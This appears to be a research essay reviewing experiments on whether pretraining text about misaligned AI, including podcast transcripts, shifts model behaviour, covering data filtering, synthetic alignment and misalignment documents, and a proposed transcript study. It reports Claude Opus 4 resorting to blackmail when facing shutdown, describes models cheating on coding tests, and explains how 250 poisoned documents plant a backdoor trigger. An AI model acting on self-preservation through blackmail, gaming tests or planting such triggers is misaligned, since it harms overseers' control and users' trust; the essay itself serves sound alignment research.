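Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows no strong leaning either way. A small model may have trouble telling the bad action from the good one.

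Filtering reduced bad choices to 31% on the article questions and 22% on the textbook questions. This result matters most for podcasts because it concerns text written by people. But the blocklist removed about 46.5 billion tokens from pretraining, including pages on software, biology and the military, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing stories or arguments about dangerous AI.

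Adding misalignment text raised the rate on the article questions from 45% to 51% and had no effect on the textbook questions. That is a weak result for 5.5 billion tokens of text written for this purpose. The team could afford only one training run per model, and their error estimates account for differences in question wording but not for random variation between training runs, so the six-point gap might shrink or grow if someone repeated the experiment.

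The alignment text had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The experiment therefore supports the positive half of the hypothesis better than the negative half. Stories about well-behaved AI are probably rare on the web, so an extra 1% would change the mix much more than another 1% about AI going wrong. Tice and colleagues also note that their positive documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, which hardly ever appears in a filtered model's training data.

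Given this result, an interview about how an AI could deceive its developers is less worrying if the guest also explains how the AI should behave instead. That explanation makes the interview somewhat like those positive documents.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. Afterward, the model with added misalignment text chose badly 21% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It did better than this baseline with all four system prompts the team tried and on both sets of questions, although the added text was supposed to make it worse.

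They suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on learns to recognise it, so post-training can target it more easily. Earlier work on toxic text found something similar. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. They also cannot explain why the model's rate of bad choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment text stayed the same.

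The alignment text still helped after post-training. The model trained on it made bad choices 9% of the time, which was no better than before. The post-training data dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, so the model could learn little from it about power-seeking or deception by the AI itself.

#### Text that arrives late

The team also trained versions with the synthetic text added only near the end of training, either during midtraining or in an extra 1 billion tokens of training afterward. Each approach used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth of the amount in the main experiment's pretraining.

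Adding the text late in training had more effect than spreading a larger amount throughout. Before post-training, misalignment text raised bad choices on the article questions to 67% when it came in midtraining and 74% when it came last, and on the textbook questions to 60% and 68%. This time the models still made more bad choices than the baseline after post-training, at 42% and 43% on the article questions against 34%. Late alignment text lowered bad choices, to 14% and 9% after post-training.

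The effect of text about misaligned AI seems to depend on when a model trains on it. An interview that enters a corpus through Common Crawl would mostly be scattered through pretraining, as in the condition that came out better than the baseline. An interview that a developer picks for midtraining because it is long and well edited would be closer to the condition that came out worse. These results come from single runs of a small model, so I would not rely on them heavily, but they give a reason to care more about which text developers select than about the total amount on the web.

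### Where transcripts come in

The article questions are based on 136 documents, 24 of which are podcast transcripts. The models that wrote the synthetic documents were given only the question, the two actions and a few topic labels, so a guest's reasoning or a host's objections could reach these models only if Claude had included them in the question.

The synthetic documents included lecture transcripts, along with research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The transcripts imitated a single speaker describing an AI's decision. Tice and colleagues don't report results for each form separately.

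Real transcripts were part of the ordinary web text, and the blocklist removed many of them from the filtered model's data. It searched whole documents, so longer ones were more likely to match. For example, it would remove a three-hour interview about farming if one person mentioned a robot in the first hour and the other called a bull dangerous in the third. DCLM may have contributed roughly 25 billion tokens of transcripts. If the blocklist had flagged transcripts at the average rate, it would have removed about 2.3 billion of those tokens, but the real figure is probably higher because transcripts tend to be long.

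Much of what the filter removed had little to do with AI risk. The team describes the excerpt from *The Jordan Harbinger Show* as referring to "genocidal conflict" between humans and AIs, though the excerpt never mentions AI. The filter removed podcasts along with news, fiction, research papers and text about robot football, so the filtered model's better score can't be credited to removing any one of them.

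### How the doses compare

The podcast search index posted to LessWrong in 2026 holds about 15 million tokens by its developer's count. The misalignment text in pretraining was about 330 times as large, or 500 times if the index holds only 10 million tokens, the lower estimate.

| Text | Tokens | Compared with the podcast index |
|---|---|---|
| Web text the blocklist removed from pretraining | 46.5 billion | 3,100 times |
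| Synthetic text in pretraining | 5 billion | 330 times |
| Synthetic text added late | 500 million | 33 times |
| Podcast index | 15 million | 1 |

If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, the index would add about 0.02 points to the rate of bad choices, since the 5 billion tokens (plus the midtraining share) added six points. No test of this kind could detect so small a change. The increase would be larger if a developer put the whole index at the very end of training. The 500 million tokens of late text added 29 points before post-training, so the index would add just under one point.

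Even these estimates overstate the podcasts' influence in one respect. Nearly every sentence of a synthetic document is about what an AI did and why, whereas interviews also include the guest's career, chip exports and advertisements.

There is some evidence that this dilution matters. Tice and colleagues tried adding 880 million tokens of fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers think the stories may have spent too many words on plot and scenery, or that their situations were too unlike the test. The targeted documents also included science fiction, so the result doesn't clearly support Branwen's view that models keep fiction and fact apart.

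### Why a small dose might still matter

The effect of training text need not be proportional to its amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden, unwanted behavior. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model behaves normally until someone types the trigger, and then produces gibberish.

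The researchers trained 72 models, counting repeats, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A transcript of that length would cover about 35 hours of speech, or eleven interviews the length of Shulman's.

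By this standard, there are easily enough podcasts about AI risk to affect a model of any size. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because the trigger was a phrase with no other use, so nothing else in the corpus taught the model what should follow it. A developer's prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" is related to an enormous amount of other text about AI and assistants, including text about everyday uses such as help with tax returns. A few hundred interviews would have to influence the model despite all that other text.

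The result might apply better to rare subjects. If a guest coins a term for a type of AI behaviour and nobody else uses it, a few dozen copies of the transcript may well determine how a model continues a sentence about it. Branwen makes a similar claim about Kevin Roose. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such narrow associations add up to a general tendency to behave badly. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

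Repetition is a more practical way for podcasts to gain influence. A developer who repeated the whole index 33 times in midtraining would match the late dose of 500 million tokens. That would be a strange choice for most developers, but three or four passes over well-edited long documents seems plausible. The team also found that models usually reached their final rate of bad choices fairly early in midtraining, so less text might have been enough. It is hard to say how much less, because by the first measurement, after 8.4 billion tokens, the models had already trained on about 84 million synthetic tokens, more than five times the size of the index.

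### Later tests

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a bigger model, about the size of its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model. OpenAI trained one on 340 million tokens of the alignment text, one on the same amount of the misalignment text, and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training that might hide the differences between them.

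On the original test questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between their scores. In tests based on chat conversations, the models trained on alignment text and on misalignment text mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of text may make alignment more prominent for the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more readily. If so, a podcast full of warnings could slightly improve a model's behaviour.

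The original result may still hold. The OpenAI researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that the effect of text added earlier might last longer, and that some models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. They also used only one kind of document. Still, if half a million pages of tailor-made text barely change how a model acts as an agent, a few hundred interviews are unlikely to do more.

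Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used an invented world to test when such training fails. Their models assign ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. In the main experiment, a model trained first on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13%.

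The altered model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but it didn't act on it. Testers could miss a change like this if they only ask a model for its opinions or have it pick between two written options.

In another experiment, which is more relevant to interviews, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples to see whether the model would apply rules that had appeared only in midtraining. The largest model followed the two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the midtraining. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed a model applying those rules with general descriptions of them. Podcast guests mostly describe what AI systems might do and seldom give a detailed example of one making a particular choice, so their words would presumably have less effect than the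 documents in either experiment. The study's settings are artificial, though, and its post-training was much shorter than a company's.

### What AI companies and others have claimed

In May 2026 Anthropic put forward a case of self-fulfilling misalignment in its own model, Claude Opus 4, which had resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Other outlets focused on fiction. For example, Euronews's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought it had found the reason in stories online.

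"Internet text" covers much more than fiction, and would include a transcript of Yudkowsky on Bankless. But headlines overstated the claim. Silicon Canals (2026) corrected its article in October because it had presented the researchers' preferred hypothesis as a proven cause. To prove it, Anthropic would have to train a comparable Claude without that text, which would be very expensive. OpenAI's experiment included a blackmail test, on which the model trained with extra misalignment text did no worse than the model trained without it. That counts somewhat against Anthropic's explanation, although OpenAI's baseline had also trained on internet text, including stories about evil robots.

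The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, thinks that pretraining has only "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. One reader of its blog suggested a possible exception but thought it very unlikely. If pretraining made a model clever enough, it could avoid trying certain actions during later training, so that the training never rewarded or punished them. The results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues mostly fit the group's view, while the late-insertion results of Tice and colleagues are the best evidence against it.

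### An experiment on transcripts

None of these studies compares a conversation with an essay that makes the same points. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) comes closest in design. It compared how well pro-animal material generalised when written as ordinary documents and when written as pairs of questions and compassionate answers. However, a single question and answer is still very different from a three-hour argument.

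A proper test for transcripts would need at least three versions of the training text. The first would present interviews about AI risk as dialogue, with speaker names. The second would turn each interview into an essay of the same length, with the same claims and objections in one writer's voice. The third would replace the interviews with ones on unrelated subjects. Shulman's argument about hacked servers would appear as his answers to Patel in the first version and as part of an essay in the second, and would be absent from the third. A language model should rewrite the text in all three versions, because otherwise only the essays would sound machine-written.

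The experiment should also vary the amount of text, from one copy of the podcast index to the 33 copies that match the late dose. If 33 copies change the model but one copy doesn't, podcasts matter only to developers who deliberately select and repeat them. If the dialogues and essays have different effects at the same dose, the speaker names and objections that captions and filters tend to lose are worth preserving or removing, depending on the direction of the difference. A fourth version without speaker names would show whether a raw Whisper transcript has the same effect as an edited one.

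Claude wrote some of the existing test questions from the same podcasts the researchers would be training on, so the textbook questions would be safer, as would tests in which the model acts as an agent. The researchers would also need several runs of each version, because the expected differences are small.

None of this has to be expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, but they have released the models, so other researchers could start from the unfiltered one. Training it on another billion tokens and then running full post-training would take roughly 1% of that computing, or a few hundred dollars a run, so thirty runs would cost less than training one model from scratch.
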